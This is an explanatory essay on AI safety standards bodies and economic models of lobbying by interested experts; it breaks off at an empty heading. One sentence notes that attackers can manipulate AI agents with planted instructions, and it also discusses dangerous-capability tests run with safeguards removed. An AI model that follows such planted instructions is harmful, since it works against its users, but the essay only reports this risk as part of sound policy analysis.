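# One or Several Standards Bodies for AI Safety

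## What standards bodies do and how their number can vary

A standards body is an organisation that writes technical or procedural rules for others to follow. Some are government agencies, some are private associations, and some mix the two. British engineers set up the first national one as a committee in London in 1901, when builders could not agree even on the size and weight of a girder. AI safety standards are more recent. They set out how a company should test, document and control an AI system so that it does not cause serious harm, and several organisations around the world now write them.

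People disagree about whether one body should write the standards for a given subject or several bodies should write rival ones. The number of bodies affects how much the people writing a standard learn from companies and campaign groups with inside knowledge, how easily an industry can bend the standard to its own benefit, and how strict the standard is.

### Writing a standard and giving it force

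In the plainest sense, a standard is an agreed way of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) separates technical standards, which cover the design or testing of a product, from management standards, which cover how an organisation runs itself, such as who signs off on a risk or what staff do after an accident. Both are more concrete than the statements of principle about fairness and accountability that governments and companies have issued over the past decade. Lawyers usually use "standard" to mean an open-ended test such as reasonable care, but an AI safety standard has to be precise enough for someone to check whether it has been met.

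A standard for dangerous-capability testing would list the tests a company must run before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The tests might check whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The standard would also specify whether testers work with the model's safeguards switched off, how many attempts they get, and what result stops the release. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, names five components of an effective AI standard: performance requirements, disclosures about data, methods of validation, protection against attacks, and a statement of how much risk is acceptable. Acceptable risk is hard to set because an expert can measure how much help a model gives an amateur biologist, but no measurement settles how much help is too much. Yoo would compare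 the risk with what happens in the real world without the system instead of demanding zero risk, though a campaign group might well disagree.

Standards involve four jobs, often done by different organisations: writing the standard, testing against it, certification and enforcement. In certification, an outside auditor examines a product or a company and attests that it meets the standard. Enforcement means that somebody can penalise those who fall short. The international committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how a company manages its AI work, does not certify anyone. Auditors do that, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists another project of the same committee on requirements for those auditors.

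In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office, tests frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But CAISI has no enforcement power, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that neither federal agencies nor AI companies were legally required to listen to it. CAISI had apparently run its own tests a few days before the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, but those tests seem to have had little influence.

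Most standards are voluntary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) points out that a voluntary standard can become binding when lawmakers refer to it in a regulation. The European Union's AI Act keeps official European standards voluntary but gives companies that follow them a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat a company as meeting the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirement.

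Buyers can have a similar effect by refusing to purchase a system that does not meet a standard. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, CAISI has begun to work with the General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's buying, on ways to evaluate AI systems. If a model injures someone and the victim sues, Mueller and Yoo note, the developer can offer its adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though this does not decide the case. An insurer could make compliance a condition of cover. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards over traditional regulation, say one of the strongest pressures is the fear that government will impose harsher rules if the voluntary ones look weak.

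### One body, several bodies, and who picks the standard

In a *consolidated structure*, one body sets the standards for a given matter. In a *competing structure*, two or more bodies set rival standards for the same matter. In a *divided structure*, several bodies each set standards for a different matter, so they do not compete.

Counting organisations is therefore not very informative. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes standards for certifying where a photograph or video came from, while MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, develops benchmarks for the performance and safety of AI systems. They do different work, so neither loses anything if the other succeeds. The structure can also differ from one job to the next. For example, a country might have a single standard for testing and a dozen auditors competing to certify companies against it.

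Standards bodies sometimes compete. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several other browser developers lost patience with the slow pace of the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo regard this as healthy, since a slow body will lose its participants. They also cite Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to a local network because it had better range and speed. But while people notice when their own connection is slow, most of the people an unsafe model would harm don't choose its safety standard. Mueller and Yoo also concede that some AI standards will cost a company money without any immediate return.

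Much depends on the *selection rule*, meaning whatever determines which of several standards applies. Suppose two bodies write standards for testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. One requires thirty days of tests by the developer's own staff, while the other requires ten days of tests by outsiders.

If the developer chooses, a company in a hurry will take the standard that requires ten days of outside tests, and a secretive company will take the one that requires thirty days of in-house tests, so each avoids the requirement it minds most. If the buyer chooses, a hospital that cannot judge a model for itself may insist on outside testers, while a customer who cares only about price will not insist on either standard. If a government agency chooses, the standard it rejects has no force, and the two bodies will try to please the agency instead of the developers.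 If the developer must meet both standards, it has to do both sets of tests, which is more than either body proposed. The same two bodies and standards therefore make a strict requirement easier to avoid when the developer chooses, but add requirements when the developer must meet both.

Mueller and Yoo consider a hypothetical case in which companies move to a lenient venue and write a relaxed standard there, while campaign groups, academics and independent engineers stay behind and write a much stricter one. They argue that a company that adopted the relaxed standard would risk a public backlash and perhaps regulation, so a race to the bottom is not inevitable. Their argument relies on the public noticing which of the two technical documents a company has followed.

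### Who sets AI standards in late 2026

The earliest coordinated international effort is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations whose members are national bodies. The committee dates from 2017 and has produced dozens of standards, mostly on terminology and management. Fort described its limits as of 2024: it waits for members to propose topics, typically revises a standard only every five years, and keeps most of its texts behind a paywall.

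The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to its own *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Fort reports that critics of its procedures complain of low-quality or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies have dropped out. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, draws its participants disproportionately from the United States. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes an IEEE standard that sets measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

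In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, whose more than 300 experts write the official standards for the AI Act. Its work is tied more directly to law than that of any other body discussed here.

The American arrangement is looser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It also convenes a consortium of about 280 organisations. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the consortium will write "zero drafts", which are early texts for private standards bodies to take up. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no record of the group's meetings or accomplishments.

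CAISI is part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. An executive order has since renamed it CAISSI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), though most writing about the centre still uses "CAISI". It helps industry develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. All five major American frontier developers give it early access to their models, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026. The White House finalised its own voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by the time of CBS News' September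 report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Frontier Model Forum is a small alliance of leading AI companies that identifies good practice for developing large models safely. OpenAI has announced that it is working with Anthropic and Google on something more formal, a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

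These bodies overlap most in AI risk management. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) cites evidence that organisations often treat ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act as separate compliance tracks, each with its own team, risk register and monitoring reports. To ease the problem, NIST has published "crosswalks", documents that match its framework to international standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 and prEN 18286, a draft European standard for quality management under the AI Act, diverge more sharply. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how this affects a company that builds an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, on top of another company's model. The model's supplier may be certified under the international standard while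 the agent's builder has to satisfy the European one, and nobody has issued an authoritative guide for translating between them. The law favours the European standard inside the EU, while companies and their customers decide which to use elsewhere.

Standards bodies whose work overlaps can still cooperate. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) cites agreements of 1991 and 2016 under which the European and international bodies cooperate on technical work, and ISO lists IEEE, ITU and MLCommons among the organisations in formal liaison with SC 42. For a long time, standards bodies had little to compete over in dangerous-capability tests for frontier models. Fort found in 2024 that they had concentrated on general AI and that standards for testing and measurement needed more work.

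### Private technical information and opposing interests

A standards body for frontier AI depends on developers for technical information, whereas a committee that wants to know how much weight a girder can bear can buy one and test it. The developer holds the unreleased model, the version without safeguards, and the results of its internal tests, and it alone knows what a given safeguard would cost to run. CAISI can examine models with reduced or removed safeguards because developers provide them under voluntary agreements. Facts about a system's risks or the cost of making it safer are *private technical information* when someone outside the standards body knows them and the body does not. Mueller and Yoo judge that private companies collectively have more expertise than regulators, but that it is spread unevenly because large firms can employ specialists whom small ones cannot afford.

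The parties that hold such information usually want something from the standard. An *interest group* is a company, trade association, campaign group or other party that tries to influence a standard. SC 42's liaison list includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical devices. In early 2026 CAISI asked for information on the security of AI agents. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had already published a paper on the subject, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* summarises. The council warned that capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and that attackers can manipulate agents with planted instructions, and it urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards. An official who reads the paper learns something useful about agents from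 a group with a stake in the outcome, but cannot easily find out what the group left out.

Interest groups are *aligned* when they want to move a standard in the same direction and *polarised* when they want to move it in opposite directions. Two developers that both want a shorter testing period before release are aligned, even if one would cut it by a week and the other by a month. A developer that wants fewer tests and a campaign group that wants more are polarised.

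AI companies do not always want the same things from a standard. A large developer with its own testing staff may welcome a demanding standard that a start-up could not afford to meet. A company that releases its model's weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model, has reason to oppose a standard that relies on safeguards staying in place, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers may be happy with one. Companies that build products on other people's models tend to want the model's developer to do the testing and paperwork, and the developer would rather they did it. The same two companies can therefore be aligned on one question, such as how long testing should take, and polarised on another, such as who has to pay for it.

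## Models of lobbying: what a single body can learn from interested experts

Since the early 1980s, economists have built models of a decision maker who relies for facts on someone with a stake in the decision. They use *informational lobbying* to mean trying to sway the decision maker by choosing what to tell them, rather than by paying or threatening them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the models into two families. In *cheap talk*, the expert can claim anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. With *verifiable evidence*, the expert can stay silent but cannot lie. A developer's complaint that a month of testing would ruin the company is cheap talk, while a test result that an outsider can reproduce is close to verifiable evidence.

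### Cheap talk from one expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the basic model of cheap talk. In a simple version, the strictness of a standard ranges from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (the strictest standard anyone would consider). The right strictness, *t*, depends on how dangerous the system is. The developer knows *t*, but the standards body knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The body sets a standard *s* and tries to minimize the squared error, (*s* − *t*)². The developer would like the standard to be *t* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*. In this example, *b* = −0.1, so the developer always wants a standard slightly laxer than the right one.

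Exact reports would not be credible here. If the body believed whatever figure it heard, a developer that knew the right strictness was 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the strictness it wanted. The body would anticipate this and add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would then report 0.4, and so on.

Vague reports can survive. Suppose the developer says only "mild" or "severe", and says "mild" whenever *t* is below some cut-off *a*. On hearing "mild", the body knows that *t* lies between 0 and *a*, and its best choice is the midpoint, *a*/2. On hearing "severe" it chooses (1 + *a*)/2. The arrangement is stable only if a developer exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which word it uses, which means that its favourite standard, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two standards on offer:

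*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = −0.1 the cut-off is 0.7, and the body sets the standard at 0.35 after "mild" and 0.85 after "severe". A developer at 0.65 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "mild". A developer at 0.75 wants 0.65, so it truthfully says "severe", because "mild" would put the standard further below 0.65 than "severe" puts it above.

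The average squared error inside an interval of length *L* is *L*²/12, and *t* falls in that interval with probability *L*. The body's expected loss is therefore (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. With no information, it would set 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. One biased developer that can send only two messages therefore reduces the expected loss by more than 60%.

Sobel and Crawford prove that in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side wants to depart from on its own), the expert divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one *t* lies in. In this version, each interval must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.1, two intervals fit, since a third would have negative length. At 0.05, three fit, with lengths of about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, and the loss falls to 0.016. At 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1, so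 the developer would say "mild" whatever the facts. At that bias or any larger one, the body learns nothing. Even at a small bias, there is always another equilibrium in which the body ignores the developer and the developer therefore says nothing useful.

The developer does not get a laxer standard on average. The standards 0.35 and 0.85, weighted by how often each occurs, average 0.5, which is what the body would have set without the developer's advice. The body already allows for the developer's bias, but the bias still makes the advice less precise, which hurts the developer too. The developer's expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.093 if it could not advise the body at all.

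### A second opinion

Standards bodies usually hear from more than one party. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision maker consults two fully informed experts one after the other. Consulting both instead of one never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, although even then they do not reveal everything they know.

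An opponent can give the developer a reason to report honestly. Suppose the example above also includes a campaign group that, like the developer, knows *t*, but wants a standard of *t* + 0.1. The developer first names a figure, which the body adopts unless the campaign group objects. If the group objects, it may demand any standard at least 0.2 above the developer's figure, and the body will grant it. Suppose the right strictness, *t*, is 0.6, so the group wants 0.7. If the developer reports 0.6, the lowest standard the group can demand is 0.8, which is no nearer to 0.7 than 0.6 is, so it lets the figure stand. If the developer reports 0.5 instead, the group can demand exactly 0.7, which leaves the developer worse off than if it had been honest.

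This works only up to 0.8, because no standard can be stricter than 1. A developer that knows *t* is 0.95 can report 0.9, and the campaign group has no room left to punish it. For dangerous systems the body can learn only that *t* is above 0.8, so it sets 0.9. Its expected loss is still under 0.001, far below 0.031. Krishna and Morgan find that a further round of rebuttal may let the body learn *t* exactly.

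The improvement depends on both groups knowing *t* exactly, because a campaign group that was guessing *t* would object to honest figures as well as dishonest ones. It also depends on the body granting certain demands if they are made, although nobody makes them when all goes to plan.

The order in which experts report also matters. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, study two experts who report at the same time, and find that even a like-minded pair can reveal everything. If the body adopts the stricter of two developers' figures, neither gains by reporting a looser one, since the other's honest figure would prevail. But the two could defeat this rule with a phone call, by agreeing that both will report looser figures.

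Opponents who report simultaneously can also reveal everything if their biases are small relative to the scale, but the body has to punish any contradiction between their reports by setting a standard that neither would have lied to get. If the developer reported 0.5 and the campaign group 0.6, the body might set 0.9. Ambrus and Takahashi are wary of equilibria in which the policy lands far from both experts' reports, and they show that full revelation becomes much rarer when such equilibria are excluded.

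A standard usually settles several questions at once, which gives the body another way to use opposed experts. Suppose it must set both the number of days of testing and the amount of detail a developer must publish. The developer wants too few days of testing but the right amount of detail, while the campaign group wants too much detail but the right number of days. The body can ask the developer about detail and the campaign group about days, and neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that with more than one dimension and more than one expert, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. Each expert reports only along the direction in which its interests coincide with the body's.

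The working-paper version shows that the method works if losses are quadratic, as above, the two groups report simultaneously, and their ideal points are linearly independent, meaning that the groups do not pull along the same line. The method fails when two groups disagree about everything in exactly opposite directions, because they then pull along one line.

Ambrus and Takahashi add that the range of possible policies must be large relative to the biases. They imagine a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare on the advice of a left-wing analyst who favours education and a right-wing one who favours the military. Following Battaglini, she would take the military figure from the left-wing analyst and the education figure from the right-wing one. But the two figures may add up to more than the budget, and spending on healthcare cannot be negative.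 She then needs a response that rewards neither analyst for the contradiction, and none exists if the biases are large and point in different directions. The same problem would arise for a standard that divided a fixed number of testing days between cyberattacks, biological weapons and everything else.

### Evidence that experts can hide but not forge

A body that can check evidence can assume the worst about anything it has not seen, a strategy that does not work against claims it cannot check. Suppose a developer has a test result on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and the body knows that the result exists but not what it is. A developer with a 1 will publish it. Silence then implies a 2 or worse, so a developer with a 2 does better to publish than to be grouped with developers who have worse results. The same reasoning applies to the 3 and then the 4, until only a developer with a 5 stays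 silent, and the body can infer that result from the silence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, question the conventional wisdom that competition among lobbyists reveals the facts. A sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition. A naive or ill-informed one needs help, and competition alone is not generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

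To be sceptical in this way, the body has to know which way the expert leans and that the expert has the evidence. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) shows that when the direction of the bias is uncertain, some experts can get exactly the outcome they want by disclosing selectively. And if an expert might honestly have no evidence, one with unfavourable evidence can pretend to have none.

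How much this second problem matters depends on who the experts are. Suppose a system is equally likely to be hazardous or safe, and there is a 60% chance, independently for each of two groups, that the group can prove which it is. The body should be strict if the system is hazardous and lax if it is safe.

If both groups want a lax standard, they will show proof of safety and withhold proof of hazard. A sceptical body is strict unless someone proves safety. It errs only when the system is safe and neither group can prove it, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. A credulous body, which is lax unless someone proves a hazard, errs whenever the system is hazardous, or 50% of the time, because neither group will reveal that proof.

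If the groups are polarised, one will show any proof of safety it has, and the other any proof of hazard. The sceptical body errs when the system is safe but the group that wants lax rules has no proof, which has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). The credulous body errs when the system is hazardous but the group that wants strict rules has no proof, which also has a 20% chance.

| What the two groups want | Strict unless someone proves safety | Lax unless someone proves a hazard |
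|---|---|---|
| Both want laxity | 8% wrong | 50% wrong |
| One wants each | 20% wrong | 20% wrong |
| Both want strictness | 50% wrong | 8% wrong |

Compared with lobbying only for laxity, polarisation therefore cuts a credulous body's errors from 50% to 20% but raises a sceptical body's errors from 8% to 20%. The group that wants strictness doesn't help the sceptical body, because proof of a hazard only supports the decision it would have made anyway. The sceptical body would do just as well hearing only from the group that wants laxity, and better if it also heard from a second such group.

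The errors also differ in kind, since all those in the left-hand column are needless strictness and all those in the right-hand column let a hazard through. A body that especially wants to avoid letting hazards through therefore has a further reason to demand proof of safety.

### When like-minded experts stop helping

The like-minded pair has the advantage because its two groups hold evidence independently, so one may have proof when the other has none. If both always held the same evidence, the second group would add nothing, and the sceptical body would err 20% of the time with either pair.

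The like-minded pair can do worse than the polarised one when the scale is finer. In *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017) let the truth lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and give each expert an extreme goal, either 0 or 1. An expert who wants 0 reveals the truth only if it is lower than the standard the body would set after silence. Two experts who both want 0 therefore never reveal higher values, while a polarised pair has one expert who is willing to reveal values below that standard and another who is willing to reveal values above it. The paper proves that the best panel is polarised if the correlation between the experts' chances of knowing the truth is above a certain threshold, and like-minded if it is below.

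Their formulas can be applied to the strictness scale used earlier, with squared errors and a 60% chance that each group knows *t*. A polarised pair gives an expected loss of 0.033. A pair that both want laxity gives 0.027 if their knowledge is independent. The body sets about 0.71 if it hears nothing, so they reveal any *t* milder than that. If both groups in this pair always know *t* or both don't, the loss rises to 0.050. The losses from the polarised and like-minded pairs are equal when the correlation in whether the like-minded groups know *t* is about 0.22, so a moderate overlap in their sources is enough to make opponents the better choice.

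The result for independent experts also depends on how much weight the body gives to large mistakes. In an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, the loss rises very steeply with the size of the error, and the polarised panel does slightly better, at 1.06 against 1.07. A body that fears a rare disaster far more than a series of small misjudgements is closer to that example than to the squared-error case above.

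In *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence*, an earlier version of the theory, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2011) found that a decision maker can end up worse off when an expert becomes better informed.

### What evidence costs

The models so far assume that experts can show or hide evidence at no cost. In practice, a developer that publishes its safety tests may give away trade secrets, and one that hides them may face a fine or a whistleblower. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies both kinds of cost with several experts who draw independent evidence about the same fact. When disclosure and concealment are both free, each expert discloses exactly what it would disclose alone.

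A cost of disclosure changes this. Suppose a developer has a moderately good result and would have to pay to publish it. If it stays silent, the body will think worse of the system than the developer does. But another expert is about to report, and the developer expects that report, on average, to move the body's opinion towards what the developer believes. The developer therefore gains less from publishing and keeps its result to itself. One expert's disclosure thus discourages another's, and Kartik and colleagues show that the decision maker can end up worse off for consulting a second expert, even one with the opposite bias. Lowering the cost of disclosure helps when there is one expert but can do harm when there are several.

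The effect reverses when experts are penalized for concealing information. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. A developer that hides a poor result hopes the body will think better of the system than it deserves. But it expects the other expert's report to lower that opinion, so hiding the result gains it less and is no longer worth the risk of a fine. Each expert's openness encourages the others to be open, and an extra expert always helps. A duty to report with real penalties therefore makes it safer for a body to consult more people.

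Someone also has to pay to find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that experts work harder at this when they represent opposing sides. A single investigator might be asked to search for evidence both that a system is hazardous and that it is safe, and be paid for results that change the decision. Once she finds evidence for one side, evidence for the other would cancel it and lose her the reward, so she stops looking or hides what she finds. Two advocates do not have this problem, because each gains only when their own side wins.

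Search costs make the like-minded pair less useful to the body in the hazard example too. When the body is sceptical, a group that wants a lax standard and searches alone gets one 30% of the time (the system is safe half the time, and the group finds proof in 60% of those cases). If a like-minded group also searches, the first group's search changes the outcome only 12% of the time, because the other group has often found the proof already. If a search costs, say, a fifth of what a lax standard is worth to the group, only one group will search. The body's error rate then rises back to 20%, the same as with the polarised pair.

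Consulting experts with opposing biases does not always make them do more research. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (2017), Kartik, Lee and Suen argue that a decision maker may prefer to hear from a single biased expert even when others, including some with the opposite bias, are available, because each expert does less research when it expects the others to do some. Bhattacharya and colleagues summarise a model by Beniers and Swank in which the best committee depends on how much effort it takes to gather evidence. If it takes little effort, the best committee consists of people who think much like the decision maker. If it takes a lot, the best committee consists of people with extreme and opposite views.

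Xu and Suen (2012) point out in *Investment in Concealable Information* that an expert under a strict duty to disclose everything it finds has no reason to look. If the body thinks there is an even chance that a system is safe, a conclusive test is equally likely to prove it safe or unsafe, so on average the body's belief stays the same. A developer that cares only about the body's average opinion gains nothing from the test. If it can bury a bad result at some cost, it has a reason to run the test, and the body may learn more. A rule that developers must publish all their tests therefore needs to be combined with a requirement to do some testing.

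### How close the body should be to the industry

The founders of a standards body can choose how sympathetic its staff are to the industry, but theoretical results conflict on how sympathetic they should be. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews several models in which legislators deliberately delegate to an official who leans towards the lobbyists, because lobbyists tell such an official more.

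The cheap-talk example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the legislature wants the standard to equal *t*, and the developer's bias is still −0.1. A neutral body leaves the legislature with a loss of 0.031. If the body instead prefers standards 0.05 laxer than the legislature does, it disagrees with the developer by only 0.05, so the developer will use three words instead of two. The legislature's loss falls to 0.018, including the harm from the body's own leaning. If the developer wrote the standard outright, the loss would be at most 0.01. These results seem to favor capture, though only when the developer's bias is small. With a bias of 0.4, the legislature would do better to have the standard set without hearing from the developer than to let the developer write it.

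*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help a decision maker who delegates, even if that expert is at least as biased as the first. In the paper's model, the decision maker also prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

Groll and O'Halloran's own model, which is about pressure and money, leads to the opposite recommendation. An industry that wants no regulation can fight an agency's proposals with testimony, publicity and lawsuits, which are costly for the industry and burden the agency. The final rule is less strict than the agency prefers by β/2α, where β measures the burden on the agency and α the industry's cost of lobbying. A legislature that isn't swayed by contributions should therefore appoint an agency that is tougher than itself by that amount. If the pressure would lower the rule by 0.1 and the legislature wants 0.6, it should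 appoint an agency that wants 0.7. When β/2α is as large as the agency's preferred strictness, the agency gives up in advance and the industry escapes regulation without lobbying, so an absence of visible lobbying is poor evidence that an agency is independent.

A tough body has a drawback when the industry's influence comes from what it knows. In the cheap-talk example, a body that wanted standards 0.1 stricter than the legislature does would be 0.2 away from the developer. The developer would then say "mild" up to 0.9, and the legislature's loss would rise from 0.031 to 0.071. A tough body therefore suits an industry whose influence comes mainly from litigation, and a sympathetic one suits an industry whose influence comes mainly from technical knowledge, but frontier AI companies have plenty of both.

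### How well the models fit AI evaluations

Some AI evaluation results are close to verifiable evidence. If a developer reports that a specific version of its model solved a certain share of a fixed set of hacking problems, anyone with access to that version and the problems can rerun the test. CAISI already has that kind of access to some unreleased models. The models of disclosure apply reasonably well to such results, and a sceptical body can learn a lot without hearing from a campaign group.

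But it is much easier to prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One working set of instructions for a pathogen proves that the model is dangerous, whereas a hundred failed attempts to extract one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The results of the hazard example change a great deal if safety cannot be proved. Two groups that want laxity then have nothing to show, and the body errs 50% of the time whatever it does. If the body is lax unless someone proves a hazard, it errs 20% of the time with a polarised pair and 8% of the time with two groups that both want strictness. All of these errors are hazards let through. Where only danger can be proved, it matters a lot that people who want to find danger have access to the model.

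Other evaluations are hard to repeat. Testing whether a model helps amateurs plan a biological attack takes recruits, supervision and weeks of work, and the developer may have altered the model before a second team can finish. Testers also choose how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, so a developer can get a reassuring result by testing weakly, at some risk to its reputation. Reports of such results therefore fall between cheap talk and proof. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed rivals who can misreport at a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and finds that they convey only part of their information.

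A developer's claims about what a safeguard would cost to run, how many customers it would drive away, or what its next model will be able to do are mostly cheap talk, meaning that the developer can make them freely and the standards body cannot check them. How much the body can learn from them depends mostly on the developer's bias, the gap between the standard it wants and the right one. A developer that would accept nearly the right standard can say something useful about its costs, but one that wants a far laxer standard cannot, even when telling the truth.

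Several other assumptions hold only in some cases. The cheap-talk models assume that the expert knows *t* perfectly, but developers are often unsure how dangerous a model is. A large developer's silence is informative, because the body can safely assume that the developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities, but a small campaign group may be silent because it has nothing to report. Some large developers welcome demanding standards, so the body may not know which way a given developer leans. In Mezzetti's model, this uncertainty lets experts manipulate the outcome. If developers and their critics all rely on the same few public benchmarks, their evidence is highly correlated, so Bhattacharya and colleagues' result favours a polarised panel.

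A sceptical body also needs the power to act on its scepticism. An agency that can hold up a release can credibly threaten to be strict unless someone proves safety, but CAISI can't because it lacks that power.

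## Models of lobbying: what changes when there are several bodies

Nobody appears to have published a formal model that compares one AI safety standards body with several when interest groups lobby by providing information. Groll and O'Halloran note that few studies look directly at the related question of lobbying over agency rules. The comparison therefore has to rely on general theory about lobbyists, regulators and audiences, some of which fits AI standards better than the rest.

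### One decider for two regions

*Centralized decision making and informed lobbying* (Costa Lima, Moreira and Verdier, 2015) contains the closest existing model. It has two regions, each with a public that wants a certain policy and a lobby that wants a different one. Either each region has its own policymaker, who hears only from the local lobby, or a joint policymaker hears from both lobbies and sets one policy for everyone. Each lobby offers a schedule of how much money it would pay for every possible policy, and it alone knows how far it wants the policy to move.

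Suppose the publics in two regions both want new models tested for 30 days before release, and a lobbied body ends up halfway between what the public wants and what the lobby wants. A developer in one region wants to cut the period by 12 days, and a developer in the other by 16. Separate bodies cut it by 6 and 8 days. If everyone knows what the developers want, a joint body lobbied by both cuts it by the average, 7 days. If harm grows with the square of the cut, a uniform cut of 7 days does slightly less harm than cuts of 6 and 8.

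Now suppose each developer knows only that the other wants a cut of somewhere between 10 and 20 days. If the developers want cuts of *x* and *y* days, the model gives these results for the joint body:

- with full information, a cut of (*x* + *y*)/4
- with private information, a cut of (*x* + *y*)/4 − (40 − *x* − *y*)/8

With 12 and 16, the cut falls from 7 days to 5.5. The joint body sees both offers, so it knows how hard each developer is lobbying, but the developers don't know this about each other. The body can tell one developer that the other is hardly lobbying, so a shorter test will cost more. To avoid overpaying, each developer offers less for each extra day cut from the test, and both end up with less influence.

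The results differ when the groups are polarised. Suppose the developer in one region wants the period cut by 16 days and a campaign group in the other wants it extended by 12. Separate bodies would cut it by 8 days in the first region and extend it by 6 in the second. With full information, a joint body cuts it by only 1 day, because the groups nearly cancel out. With private information, it cuts it by 1.5 days. The body now gains by exaggerating the strength of each group's opponent, so each group learns to bid less when its opponent seems strong. Strong groups then meet less resistance, which favours the stronger of the two, here the developer.

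Private information therefore strengthens the case for a joint body when groups are aligned and weakens it when they are polarised. But the joint body still did less damage in both examples, and in this model it always does less on average when the two publics want the same standard, so the argument for separate bodies depends on the publics wanting different standards. If the developers' wishes are measured from the average of the two publics' ideals, the formulas imply that, for aligned groups with full information, a joint body does better only if those ideals are within about 2.4 days of each other. Private information raises that limit to 9.5 days. For a polarised pair, with the developer in the region that prefers shorter tests, it lowers the limit slightly, from 10.1 days to 10.0.

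*Fiscal Federalism and Lobbying* (Bordignon, Colombo and Galmarini, 2008) finds that lobbying does less damage under a single decision-maker when the regional lobbies conflict, and less under several when the lobbies agree, provided that each region's policy does not affect outsiders too much. That condition probably does not hold for frontier AI, since a model released under one country's standard could help someone attack another country. In a 2003 working paper, Bordignon and colleagues showed that splitting powers between the centre and the regions can work better than giving them all to either one.

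The groups in Costa Lima and colleagues' model have private information about their own wishes, not expertise that would help the policymaker judge what is good for the public. They buy influence with contributions. The nearest equivalent in standard setting may be staff time, fees and access to AI models. The separate policymakers govern different regions, so they are closer to a divided structure than to a competing one. The paper suggests further work on lobbies with socially useful information.

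### One group speaking to two bodies

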